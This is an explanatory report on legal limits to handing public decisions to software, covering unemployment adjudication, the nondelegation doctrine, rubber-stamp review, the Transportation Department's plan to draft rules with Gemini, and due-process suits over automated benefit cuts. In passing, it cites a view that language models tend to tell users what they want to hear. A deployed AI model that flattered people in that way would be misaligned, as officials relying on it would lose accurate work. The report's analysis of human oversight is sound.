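# Legal limits on delegating public and high-stakes decisions to automated systems

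## What it means to delegate a decision, and what kinds of law limit it

Delegation means giving another person, body or system the power to make or carry out a decision that is legally one's own. Legislatures delegate to agencies, agencies to their staff and contractors, and companies to their managers. All of them increasingly delegate to software as well, which now helps decide who receives unemployment benefit, who gets a loan or a job interview, and what a weapon fires at. Several bodies of law limit this delegation. In the United States they include the nondelegation doctrine (the constitutional rule that Congress may not give away its legislative power), the guarantee of due process, and a Defense Department directive on autonomous weapons. Germany, France and Australia have rules on when a computer may exercise an official's powers. The European Union regulates automated decisions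 through its data protection law, the GDPR, and its AI Act. Legislators, judges and officials made these rules at different times and for different purposes, some of them long before computers, so it helps to look first at which parts of a single decision can be delegated.

### One claim, five levels of delegation

*Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes how state agencies in the United States decide claims for unemployment insurance. When a worker loses a job and files a claim, an official called an adjudicator mainly has to decide whether the claimant earned enough in the relevant period and whether they lost the job through no fault of their own. The agency notifies the former employer, who may reply that the worker quit or that the firm had good cause for the dismissal. If the two accounts conflict, the adjudicator gathers more facts, which can take weeks,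 and then issues a determination. The worker and the employer can both appeal to an administrative law judge.

Software can enter this process at almost any point, with very different amounts of authority. Five levels cover most of the range.

| Level | What the software does | What the official does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Information | Collects the wage records and the employer's reply | Weighs them and decides |
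| 2. Recommendation | Proposes granting or refusing the claim | Decides, with the proposal in view |
| 3. Decision subject to approval | Produces the complete determination | Signs it before it takes effect |
| 4. Decision unless a person objects | Issues a determination that takes effect by default | Watches, and may stop it |
| 5. Decision alone | Issues the determination | Nothing, unless someone appeals |

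Other scales divide the range slightly differently. *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026), a study of how much autonomy programmers will grant to AI, adapts a scale from older research on automation. Its version starts with no AI and treats information and recommendation as a single step. It also marks the point where a person's sign-off becomes optional, which matters a good deal for law. In the table, this point falls between levels three and four. Up to level three, nothing happens until someone signs off. After that, the system acts unless someone intervenes, so an official who is busy or inattentive has in effect agreed.

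The state systems that Ho and colleagues surveyed do not always fit a single level. Bots that "stage the case" for an official in SNAP, the federal food assistance programme, are at level one. Nevada has worked with Google on a level-two tool that analyses transcripts and evidence from unemployment appeals and recommends a ruling, reportedly in five minutes instead of several hours. Wisconsin's tool, which the state adopted to clear a pandemic backlog, operated at two levels. It handled "holds", claims on which the agency could not immediately verify eligibility. The tool lifted the hold if the model's score was high enough and otherwise left the case to staff, so it could approve a claim alone but could not refuse one. Michigan used level-five automation to accuse people of fraud. Between 2013 and 2015 the state sent fraud findings to about 40,000 people, most without prior human review,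 and a later analysis put the error rate at 93%. Level four, in which an operator supervises a running system and can halt it, seems to be rare in benefits offices and is more familiar from weapons and industrial control.

### When the official decides only on paper

On the first three levels, the official is still legally the person who decides, but may not actually determine the outcome. Much of the law in this field depends on that distinction.

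One cause of the gap is automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too much on a machine's output. How strong it is, and whether training or warnings reduce it, are questions for experiments. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the supervisor of data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes other causes. The software has already selected which data count and drawn inferences from them before the official sees a recommendation. The official may also feel unqualified to challenge the result, or may fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later proves right. When people accept an output mainly because a system produced it, the EDPS regards the process as equivalent to an automated one and calls this "quasi-automation", a borrowed term. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects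 by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the score.

People can also trust a system too little. The French data protection authority, CNIL (2024), describes both automation bias and aversion bias, in which the decision-maker rejects the system's suggestions on principle. Something like this happened in Connecticut, where, according to Ho and colleagues, a bot for renewing food benefits lengthened the average time to a decision. Officials attributed this partly to poor training, which had led workers to mistrust the bot and repeat its work.

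Human oversight depends on the reviewer's setting as well as their psychology. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, studied a profiling algorithm in Polish job centres and found that policy, organisation, professional norms and the technology itself all shaped how far caseworkers could oversee it. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) addresses similar concerns through practical measures: a job description that expressly includes the power to override, a maximum workload for each shift, and authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. Lawyers often summarise these conditions as "meaningful human involvement", which here means review by a person with the authority, competence and information to change the outcome.

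An institution's description of its system rarely settles whether it meets that standard. The UK's information regulator, the ICO, quotes the Home Office as saying that its immigration tool IPIC "provides recommendations only", that staff accept or reject each one, and that there are no targets for either. IPIC is at level two by that description. Judging its level in practice would require knowing how often staff reject recommendations, how long they spend on each, and what else they can see. The same difficulty is emerging with AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which grades agents by the role left to the user, lists how to prevent "meaningless approvals" among its open questions.

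### Rules, discretion and learned models

An official has discretion when the law lets them choose between outcomes rather than apply a rule that fixes the outcome. The unemployment claim involves both. Checking whether the claimant earned enough is close to arithmetic, but deciding whether a resignation had a cause that the law accepts can take judgement about credibility and circumstances, and two careful adjudicators might disagree.

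US federal guidance on unemployment insurance has tried, roughly, to let software handle the arithmetic and keep people for the judgement. In a 2012 handbook, the Department of Labor acknowledged that some states issued certain determinations without an adjudicator, based only on the claimant's answers. It accepted the practice on condition that "facts must lead to only one conclusion", and required an adjudicator to intervene if they did not. Ho and colleagues think this line is very difficult to police. Their doubt is understandable, because deciding whether the facts of a case lead to only one conclusion itself takes judgement, and if software sorts the cases, the software is making that judgement.

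Automating a rule doesn't remove human choice, since someone has to turn the statute into code and decide how to handle cases its drafters did not foresee. Cuéllar and Huq (2022) argue in *Artificially Intelligent Regulation* that a person always exercises judgement about goals, relevant data and competing values. With automation, designers exercise that judgement earlier in the process. They may know little about the people affected, who may never see that judgement.

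How much people can see of the way a system decides depends partly on the kind of software. With hand-written rules, a programmer specifies each step, such as entering "layoff" in the file if the employer's form gives that as the reason. A lawyer can, in principle, compare the code with the statute line by line. A learned model has no such text, because its developers feed it past examples and adjust it until its outputs match them. Wisconsin's model learned from some four million claims that people had already decided, and it gave each new claim a score for how likely approval was to be right. It learned how adjudicators had tended to decide, including their mistakes, although the head of the state's unemployment division said that it "taught itself all of the eligibility rules". Past decisions are imperfect examples, since states met the federal standard for the quality of determinations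 only 52% of the time between 2010 and 2019. The state's auditors later found that the tool had projected weekly error rates between 5.5% and 26.8%, though it is unclear how those figures compare with the human record.

A learned model may also keep changing after it is adopted, so using one could mean delegating the rule itself as well as its application. Cuéllar and Huq imagine a legislature enacting a pollution standard as a learning algorithm, so that the permitted emissions change as factories respond. The legislature would set the goal and leave each day's limit to the algorithm.

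### Why the law limits delegation at all

One reason to limit delegation is that voters, courts or a superior should be able to identify a person who is accountable if a decision turns out badly. When US agencies began relying heavily on contractors after the Second World War, a 1962 report to President Kennedy stated that policy decisions belonged with officials "clearly responsible to the President and to the Congress". This concern predates worries about AI, and it applies to software vendors as much as to consultants.

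A general rule can give the wrong result in a particular case, and a hearing lets the claimant explain why theirs is different. Claimants also need reasons, because they can hardly contest a refusal without knowing why the agency made it. Federal auditors of unemployment decisions therefore deduct points for a poor written explanation as well as for misapplying the law.

Finally, a legislature often has a particular kind of decision-maker in mind. The Social Security Act of 1935 left the hiring of benefits staff to the states. After reports of late payments and of jobs given as political favours, Congress required the states in 1939 to hire on merit. Ever since, US law has assigned the administration of these benefits to "merit staff", civil servants chosen for ability and shielded from partisan pressure. Replacing them with software would remove the kind of decision-maker Congress chose,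 whether or not the decisions improved.

These are serious reasons, but the limits have costs, and human decision-makers have faults too. *Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) lists many of these faults, including fatigue, bias, and disability rulings that differ markedly from one official to the next. Coglianese and Lai conclude that US law contains no intrinsic barrier to automation, even where it replaces human judgement, provided that agencies act responsibly. They argue that a learning algorithm may even improve accountability, because someone must first state its goal with mathematical precision. That is a fair point about goals, but a precise goal is less help to a claimant who had an unusual reason for quitting and needs someone to take it into account. Ho and colleagues are also open to automation, and they stress how delay harms claimants. For much of 2020,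 over a third of applicants for unemployment insurance waited more than a month for their money. But they attach a firmer condition, arguing that an agency that adopts AI without evaluating it probably violates due process.

### Four kinds of limit

Lawmakers have responded to these concerns with four main kinds of rules, and the distinction matters because each kind allows a different way to comply.

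Some rules, such as the nondelegation doctrine and merit staffing requirements, limit who may hold a power. In January 2021 the Department of Labor told the states that only merit staff may advise a claimant on eligibility, analyse the facts to reach a determination, or make the determination itself. Read literally, that allows software to do little beyond level one. The software's accuracy does not matter under such a rule, because the law gives the power to someone else.

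Other rules govern the procedure owed to the person affected. The oldest in this report is due process, the US constitutional guarantee of fair procedure before the state takes away life, liberty or property. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people in Europe comparable protection by restricting decisions made without meaningful human involvement, and it also applies to private companies. An agency can often comply with such rules and keep its software by adding notice, an explanation or a human review. The person affected can usually enforce them, though typically after the harm has occurred.

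A third approach regulates how a system is designed and supervised before it causes harm. The EU AI Act does this for "high-risk" systems, with duties on the companies that build them and the organisations that use them. In a fourth approach, an institution requires its own people to obtain approval. Under Defense Department Directive 3000.09, senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them. Internal rules like this can operate early and with full access to secret information, but the institution that wants the system also enforces the rule.

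### How the legal instruments rank

The strength of a limit also depends on the kind of law that contains it. A constitution ranks highest, because courts can strike down a statute that conflicts with it. Amending the US Constitution takes two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. A statute binds agencies, and usually private parties too, until the legislature changes it. An EU regulation, such as the GDPR or the AI Act, resembles a statute more than it resembles a US regulation, which is a rule an agency makes under a statute. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state and overrides conflicting national law. Changing it normally takes a proposal from the European Commission and the agreement of both the Parliament and the Council of national ministers. A departmental directive is an order to the department's own staff. The department's leaders can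 revise it without asking the legislature, and outsiders can rarely sue to enforce it.

US benefits law also includes many letters, circulars and handbooks, which rank below statutes and regulations and can change quickly or contradict one another. The same department issued the 2012 handbook that tolerated some automated determinations and the 2021 letter that reserved determinations for merit staff. In 2023 President Biden ordered agencies to explain how automated systems fit with merit-staffing rules, and President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The Constitution doesn't mention computers, and the most specific rules about software tend to be in these easily changed documents. The 2021 letter, for example, explicitly prohibits automated findings of fraud.

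### Gradual handover

Most delegation to software happens gradually and attracts little attention. Cuéllar and Huq describe AI tools entering US agencies "unheralded and by inches". This report uses "gradual handover" to mean the transfer of decision-making authority to AI through many small steps, each of them authorised. The hardest question for the legal limits is whether individually lawful steps can add up to a loss of control.

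The federal rules for food assistance (SNAP) can miss small steps toward automation. States must report "major changes" in how they run the program, which expressly include a substantial increase in reliance on automated systems for work that merit staff used to do. But the rules only require states to report these changes, and, as Ho and colleagues note, a change that affects less than five per cent of a state's applicants or participants does not count as major. A state that automated its caseload in stages below that threshold might never have to report any of them.

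## The US nondelegation doctrine

Courts derive the nondelegation doctrine from Article I of the US Constitution, which gives "all legislative Powers" to Congress. A person or company harmed by a regulation can use the doctrine to challenge the statute behind it, and a court that agrees will strike the statute down. Congress can't waive the doctrine, but it can comply by writing enough guidance into its statutes. Courts have required so little guidance that the doctrine alone would stop very few uses of software. Judges have also developed narrower rules about who may hold a delegated power and who must approve its use, and these apply more directly to automated systems.

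### How much guidance Congress must give

Congress has left important choices to others since its first years. In 1794 it let the President impose embargoes whenever "in his opinion, the public safety shall so require", an example Justice Kavanaugh cites in his concurrence in the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025). If such grants are lawful, courts need a way to distinguish them from a transfer of legislative power.

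The Court settled on its test in *J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928). An importer objected to a statute that let the President raise or lower tariffs by up to half to equalise the costs of production at home and abroad. Chief Justice Taft, writing for a unanimous Court, upheld the statute because Congress had laid down an "intelligible principle" for the President to follow. The phrase now refers to the guidance a statute must give for its grant of power to be valid. In the Court's view, an official who follows such a principle is carrying out the law rather than making it.

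The Court has found an intelligible principle missing only twice, both times in 1935 and in provisions of the National Industrial Recovery Act. In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, Congress had let the President ban the transport of certain petroleum products without indicating whether, when or how he should do so. In *A. L. A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*, it had let him approve "codes of fair competition" for whole industries with little guidance beyond the general aim of reviving the economy.

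Since then the Court has upheld laws telling agencies to regulate in the "public interest" and to set "just and reasonable" rates. In *Mistretta v. United States* (1989), it allowed a commission to write sentencing guidelines for the federal courts, reasoning that Congress can't do its job in a complex society without delegating broadly. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein noted that the Court had used the doctrine to strike down statutes in only one year.

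Some judges and scholars believe that the doctrine was once much stronger and that the Court abandoned it during the New Deal. Keith Whittington and Jason Iuliano tested this belief in *The Myth of the Nondelegation Doctrine* (2017) by collecting more than two thousand federal and state cases from before 1940 in which delegations were challenged. They concluded that the doctrine had never really constrained broad delegations. The cases show little sign of an earlier period of strict enforcement, though the doctrine may also have led legislators to narrow some statutes in advance, which a count of lawsuits can't capture.

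A revival of the doctrine looked possible in 2019. Herman Gundy, convicted of a sex offence before Congress created a national registration scheme, argued that Congress had unlawfully let the Attorney General decide whether people like him had to register. He lost 5–3 in *Gundy v. United States*. But Justice Gorsuch's dissent, which two colleagues joined, proposed a stricter test: Congress must make the policy decisions and may leave others only to fill in details or find facts. Justice Alito voted against Gundy but offered to reconsider the doctrine in a later case, which brought the number of sympathetic Justices to four. The four did not gain a majority, and a Harvard Law Review comment on the next big case, *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), opens by describing "another bad year for nondelegation".

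### The 2025 ruling

That case was about telephone subsidies. American carriers pay into a fund that supports service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Each quarter the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) divides the fund's projected expenses by the carriers' projected revenues, and each carrier pays the resulting percentage of its own projected revenue. Consumers' Research, a non-profit, argued that the payments were a tax and that Congress had to set a numerical limit on any tax, such as a rate or a cap.

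The Supreme Court rejected the argument by six votes to three. Justice Kagan wrote that Congress had told the FCC to collect what was "sufficient" for the programme, which meant neither more nor less than it needed. This limited the FCC because Congress had also restricted the programme itself, by naming the beneficiaries and allowing subsidies only for services that are essential, affordable and already used by most households. Kagan also thought that requiring a numerical limit was a poor test, because it would invalidate a statute that set tight limits in words and uphold one with a cap so high that the agency could do almost anything. Justice Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito. Chief Justice Roberts, who had joined Gorsuch's dissent in *Gundy*, sided with Kagan.

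The test gets somewhat stricter as the stakes rise. Congress must give more guidance for a power that affects the whole economy than for the power to define a "country elevator" in the grain trade. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, notes that the three main opinions all stress this proportionality and the wider context of the statute, and that lower courts may develop both ideas. If they do, a law that let an algorithm set prices for an entire industry would have to state its purpose more fully than a law that let an algorithm sort applications.

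### The tariff case and the major questions doctrine

*Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Court's ruling on President Trump's tariffs, also concerned delegated power, but the Justices decided it by interpreting a statute. Trump had relied on a 1977 emergency-powers law to put tariffs of at least 10% on imports from every trading partner, and the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145% at one point. The law lets a President "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property in an emergency but does not mention tariffs. The Court held 6–3 that the law does not authorize them.

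Three of the six, Roberts, Gorsuch and Justice Barrett, relied partly on the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, an executive official who claims a power of great economic or political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress, because Congress is unlikely to have handed over such a power in vague words. Roberts also cited, as evidence against the President's claim, that nobody had used the law for tariffs in the half century since Congress passed it. Kagan and two colleagues reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way and saw no need for the doctrine.

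Courts use the nondelegation doctrine to decide whether Congress may delegate a power, and the major questions doctrine to decide whether it has done so. A statute that fails the nondelegation test is void, but when the executive loses on a major question, the statute survives and Congress can still grant the power by saying so clearly. Congress had done that in the law behind *Hampton*, which expressly let the President change tariffs within limits.

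An agency might therefore face a major questions challenge if it read an old statute as permission to hand a whole programme to software, particularly if no agency had tried it before. But the cases so far have depended on how much power the executive claimed, not on what tools its staff used, so they probably do not apply to routine automation of a power that an agency plainly holds.

The Court has shown little interest in going further. In June 2026 it declined to hear a case on the Environmental Protection Agency's climate authority. Clark reported in *Supreme Court rebuffs bid to curb EPA climate authority* (2026) that this avoided a broader fight over limits on the power of Congress.

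### Three ways to hand power to software

Congress could name an algorithm as the decision-maker in a statute, as with the self-adjusting pollution standard that Cuéllar and Huq imagine. An agency could let software exercise a power that Congress gave to the agency's officials. Or an agency could keep the power but rely on a system that a private vendor built and controls. The intelligible principle test applies to any grant of power by Congress, whoever receives it. Whether software may receive such power is a separate question, and lawyers have to reason about it from cases about people.

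The vendor's system raises the problem of delegating power to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Court struck down a statute that let certain coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of their industry. It called this delegation "in its most obnoxious form", because the producers' interests often conflicted with those of the firms they were regulating. Congress replaced the statute with one under which boards of coal companies proposed prices and a government agency approved, rejected or changed them. The Court upheld that version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), which means that private parties may advise as long as the agency decides.

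*Consumers' Research* shows that an agency may have to do little to count as deciding. A private company owned by an association of carriers prepares the projections that the FCC uses to calculate each quarter's payments. The challengers complained that the FCC simply rubber-stamped the projections. Kagan replied that it was enough that the company's figures could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". She reasoned that a high approval rate could mean that the FCC wasn't paying attention, but could also mean that the two bodies settled their differences informally beforehand, or that the company's task was too narrow to leave much room for dispute.

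This rule is very permissive when applied to a vendor's software. If an official must approve each output before it takes effect, as on the third level of delegation in the table above, the arrangement seems to satisfy the Constitution's limit on private power even if the official never disagrees. The fourth level, where an output takes effect unless someone objects, is less certain. Under an FCC rule of that kind, a published percentage was "deemed approved" after 14 days without further action. Kagan accepted the rule, but she stressed that the Commission had already reviewed the projections and published the percentage before the 14 days began. That earlier human step would be missing if software decisions took effect only because nobody objected.

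The Court also rejected the theory on which the challengers had won in the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that Congress's grant of power to the FCC and the FCC's reliance on the company were unlawful in combination even if each was lawful alone. Kagan answered that the two raised different concerns, one about agencies legislating and the other about private parties governing, so neither made the other worse. She distinguished an earlier case in which two layers of job protection had each weakened the President's power to remove officials. That leaves some room to argue that a series of delegations could together be unlawful if each one weakened the same person's control.

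### Agencies that pass on their own power

When an agency passes a power on to someone else, this is called subdelegation, and courts usually ask first whether the statute allows it. The leading case is *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), from the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The FCC had to determine where new telephone companies needed access to the established companies' networks in order to compete. It left many of those determinations to state regulators, and the court ruled that it could not do so. Courts presume that Congress lets an agency head delegate to subordinates, but not to outsiders unless Congress has authorised it, because delegating to outsiders makes responsibility harder to trace. Outsiders may still gather facts or offer advice.

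In the same decision, the appeals court warned that an agency may not rubber-stamp an outsider's decisions and call them advice. This seems to conflict with Kagan's "regardless of how freely given", but both can stand because the appeals court was interpreting what Congress had permitted in a statute, while the Supreme Court was deciding what the Constitution forbids. For someone challenging an automated decision, the statutory argument therefore looks more promising than the constitutional one. The argument would be that Congress gave the power to "the Secretary" and expected the Secretary or the Secretary's staff to use it.

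The answer would then depend largely on whether software counts as a subordinate or an outsider. A system that an agency's own staff built, and can inspect and change, resembles a subordinate. A commercial model that a company can retrain or withdraw looks more like an outsider, even if it runs on the agency's computers. Congress could settle the question for any programme by expressly allowing or forbidding automation.

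The Appointments Clause of the Constitution adds another limit. It requires the President to appoint principal officers with the Senate's consent, and allows Congress to let the President, the courts or heads of departments appoint lesser ones. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission's administrative judges were officers because they held continuing posts and exercised significant authority. Staff had appointed them, so Raymond Lucia, an investment adviser one of them had found liable, won a new hearing before a different judge. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Court found a violation because no superior could review the rulings of the judges who decide patent disputes, and it let the director of the Patent Office review them.

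Nobody can appoint a program to an office, but *Arthrex* suggests that software could do an officer's job under the Appointments Clause if a superior had the power to reverse its rulings. The Court required such a superior for human judges' rulings, and the same requirement presumably applies to rulings that software makes alone. But the Court required only that the director be able to review a ruling, so a director who almost never did so would still comply.

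The Court has since given the President more control over officials generally. *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government's regulatory structure* (Totenberg, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Court struck down most of the limits that had protected the independence of regulatory agencies. That ruling concerned who controls agencies rather than what they may delegate, but it fits the same insistence on a chain of command.

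### Coglianese and Lehr's case for "regulating by robot"

Coglianese and Lehr (2017) argue in *Regulating by Robot* that the nondelegation doctrine is not a serious obstacle to rulemaking by software. In the system they describe, officials would supply a set of possible rules, and the software would simulate how an industry might respond to each and choose the rule with the best result. The most advanced version would also issue that rule immediately.

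Their argument starts from the fact that a learning algorithm needs an objective function, a mathematical expression of what it should maximise or minimise, and can't write its own. An intelligible principle likewise states what an agency should aim for. They reason that if the courts accept a goal as loose as the "public interest", a goal precise enough for a computer to calculate must also be enough. If Congress deliberately authorised such a system, it would presumably also know that it had to supply the goal.

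The Court objected to the coal producers in *Carter Coal* because the producers had interests of their own. Coglianese and Lehr argue that an algorithm has no such interests and is designed to meet whatever goals officials specify. Officials also stay in control, they argue, because officials choose the options, can reject the result, and can change the software or switch it off. They compare even a system that issues rules automatically to a measuring instrument. An appeals court once allowed the FCC to use a private firm's audience measurements in deciding who could own radio stations, because the FCC remained the judge of what served the public interest. Similarly, food safety officials do not delegate authority to a thermometer when they use one to work out how cold to keep fish.

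The last step covers an agency that adopts software without instruction from Congress. A statute that names "the Administrator" already lets the Administrator rely on instruments and junior staff, provided that the Administrator can endorse or override what they produce. Coglianese and Lehr treat software the same way. They concede that officials may be unable to supervise a very fast system as it runs and might only be able to correct it afterwards, and that judges might feel a particular aversion to algorithms.

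This last step is weaker now than when they wrote. They thought courts would probably accept an agency's own view that its statute permitted machine learning, because judges then deferred to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes. The Supreme Court ended that deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what power Congress gave the agency.

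### What an objective leaves open

A stated objective may settle much less than it seems to. Suppose Congress tells the Department of Transportation to set a speed limit for trains carrying toxic chemicals that protects the public "at reasonable cost", and the department has software choose between 40 and 30 miles an hour. Suppose also that accidents would kill ten people a year at 40 and four at 30, but the lower limit would cause delays costing $60 million a year. The software can't compare the two limits until someone decides how much preventing a death is worth. At $5 million a life, the higher limit has the lower total cost ($50 million against $80 million), but at $15 million a life, the lower limit does ($120 million against $150 million). The choice depends on whether a life is valued at more or less than $10 million, which the words "reasonable cost" do not settle.

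The objective function contains a policy choice that Congress never made. If an official makes that choice, it is ordinary discretion, which the courts have long allowed. If a programmer or vendor makes it, perhaps without noticing that it matters, no accountable person has decided the policy. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Court said that an agency can't cure an unlawful delegation by adopting limits of its own, so even a precise objective written by the agency doesn't count towards the guidance Congress must give.

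*Consumers' Research* also weakens the argument that replacing vague goals with precise ones limits an agency's power. Kagan pointed out that a numerical cap can be exact and still leave an agency almost unlimited power. So can an objective function. For example, an instruction to maximise national income would be computable but would permit nearly any regulation.

Coglianese and Lehr are still probably right about how a court would rule on the kind of system they describe, though mainly because the intelligible principle test is so easy to pass. The statute in the train example would very likely survive, whether a person or a program chose the speed, because "reasonable cost" resembles phrases that the Court has already upheld.

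Coglianese and Lehr's argument fits general-purpose language models less well. In 2017 they wrote that algorithms "could not themselves craft regulatory content de novo", and they relied on this to show that important discretion stayed with people. A language model can now draft an entire regulation, including definitions, exceptions and deadlines that nobody specified. Developers train these models to produce likely text and follow instructions across every subject. An official can put the statutory goal in a prompt, but the model does not calculate how well each possible rule would serve that goal.

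Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, describes further ways a language model differs from a measuring instrument. A model may give different answers to the same question, and its answers tend to match what users want to hear. Ascher, a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, accepts that some of these faults may fade as the technology improves. He prefers to compare a model to a junior employee, whose drafts can be very useful but need a manager's real attention. This comparison seems closer to the legal position than the thermometer does. Senior officials have always signed rules that other people wrote, and courts have not treated the drafting as a delegation. When a language model does the drafting, the argument that people remain in control therefore depends almost entirely on the review before the signature.

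### The Transportation Department's plan to draft rules with Gemini

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation was planning to write regulations with Google's Gemini, a family of language models. The report drew on department records and interviews with six staff members. According to meeting notes, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said "We want good enough" and that getting a draft rule from Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. He wanted rules to go from idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days.

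At a demonstration the month before, a presenter told more than a hundred employees that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. The sample it produced looked like a notice of a proposed rule, but one attendee recalled that the rule's text was missing. A staff member briefed on the matter said the department had already used AI to draft a still-unpublished aviation rule. The department did not respond to ProPublica's request for comment. Two senior technology officials elsewhere in the administration doubted Zerzan's claim that the department was leading a wider federal effort, and one of them called the claim marketing. The Treasury, however, has reported a tool that can identify regulations to rescind and draft the documents.

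A nondelegation challenge to a rule made in this way would almost certainly fail. Congress gave the department its power in statutes that include guiding principles, and Gemini's draft has no legal force until an official adopts it. Google has a smaller role than the private company in *Consumers' Research*, which supplied official projections every quarter. The rule would comply with the Appointments Clause if a properly appointed officer issued it.

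The argument about rubber-stamping is stronger in principle but hard to prove. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court required the official who decides a case to consider the evidence, though assistants may sift it first. When the same dispute returned in 1941, the Court said the parties should not have questioned the Secretary of Agriculture about how he reached his decision. A challenger who suspects an official of signing a model's draft unread would therefore have trouble getting that official to testify.

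The more serious legal risk comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules. An agency must usually publish a proposal, respond to significant public comments and explain its final decision. A court can set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", and an invented fact or an ignored objection could be enough to make it so. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, also argues that an agency can't meet these duties by proofreading a model's output, even if the output has no obvious mistakes. Ascher calls this argument reasonable but untested. It has some support in older cases on computer modelling, where courts insisted that responsibility for policy "remains with the agency rather than the computer".

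This would make the quality of the review matter, unlike the constitutional rule on private advisers. Ascher suggests that officials should use a model only where checking its work takes less effort than doing the work themselves. A lawyer can quickly check whether a draft rule is consistent with one named court decision, but checking that it is consistent with every relevant decision would take about as long as the original research. He also argues that the number of people available to review should limit how much text an agency generates. But ProPublica found that the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than a hundred lawyers, since Trump returned to office.

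In July, Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, described mounting concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. In August, a Society of Environmental Journalists notice, *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), reported former federal officials' warnings that courts might overturn actions associated with AI.

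A challenger would first have to find out that an agency had used a model. Ascher therefore urges advocates to press the Transportation Department for disclosure, in court and in their comments on proposed rules, and he recommends that the department's own reviewers see the prompts used to produce each draft. A prompt that asked for the best case for repealing a rule would be useful evidence that the department had made up its mind before it heard from the public.

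## US lawsuits over automated benefit, employment and sentencing decisions

People harmed by automated decisions have done better in US courts than people who challenged delegation itself. Most successful plaintiffs accepted that the agency had the power it was using. They argued that it had cut their benefits, threatened their jobs or taken their money without fair procedure, or that it had adopted a formula without properly consulting the public.

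### What fair procedure requires

Due process protects property, including benefits that a person already qualifies for and public jobs from which an employer can fire someone only for good cause. Due process does not bind private employers, lenders or insurers.

Courts decide how much procedure the state owes with the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They weigh how much the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake and how far an extra safeguard would reduce that risk, and how much the safeguard would burden the government. George Eldridge wanted a hearing before the government stopped his disability payments. He lost because the decision to stop them rested largely on medical reports and he could have a full hearing afterwards. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Supreme Court had required a hearing before a state cut off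 welfare, since people on welfare may have nothing else to live on while they wait for a later hearing.

The test applies equally to human and automated decisions. It can require an inexpensive safeguard, most commonly a notice that gives reasons, even for a system that is usually right. In *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit listed several rulings on this point, including one from Alaska, where the state had cut Medicaid care hours without showing "how and why" its assessment tool led to that result.

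State administrative procedure acts, like the federal one, require agencies to consult the public before adopting a binding rule. Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, explains what counts as binding with an example about petrol stations. If the Federal Trade Commission issues guidance that hiding octane ratings is deceptive, it must still prove deception in every case. If it adopts a full rule after public comment, it only has to prove that a station did not post the ratings. A formula that fixes everyone's benefits is binding in the same way as the full rule, so an agency will usually have to consult the public before adopting it.

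### Idaho's care budgets

Idaho's Medicaid programme pays for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities to live at home or in the community instead of in an institution. An assessor interviews each person and fills in an inventory of needs, and software turns the answers into an annual budget. The software starts with a fixed sum and adds or subtracts an amount for each answer. One plaintiff's calculation for 2011–12 started at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, for a total of $30,167.94 before further adjustments.

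Participants sued after Idaho sent out notices of lower budgets in 2011. The ACLU of Idaho, which represents them, says on its page *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the state called its formula a trade secret and refused to disclose it. Judge B. Lynn Winmill halted the cuts because the notices did not explain them, and an appeals court agreed in 2015. The restored assistance is worth about $30 million a year, according to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*.

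The lawsuit also revealed how the state built the tool, as Winmill describes in *Memorandum Decision and Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2016). Officials started with 3,512 records but could use only 733. Many of the others had missing or unbelievable data, including a budget of $24 million for one person. The state's staff estimated that the tool gave 10% to 15% of participants too little money. They knew it needed recalibrating every year but had not done so. Staff used to review budgets on request and raised 62% of those they reviewed, but the state had since abolished that review.

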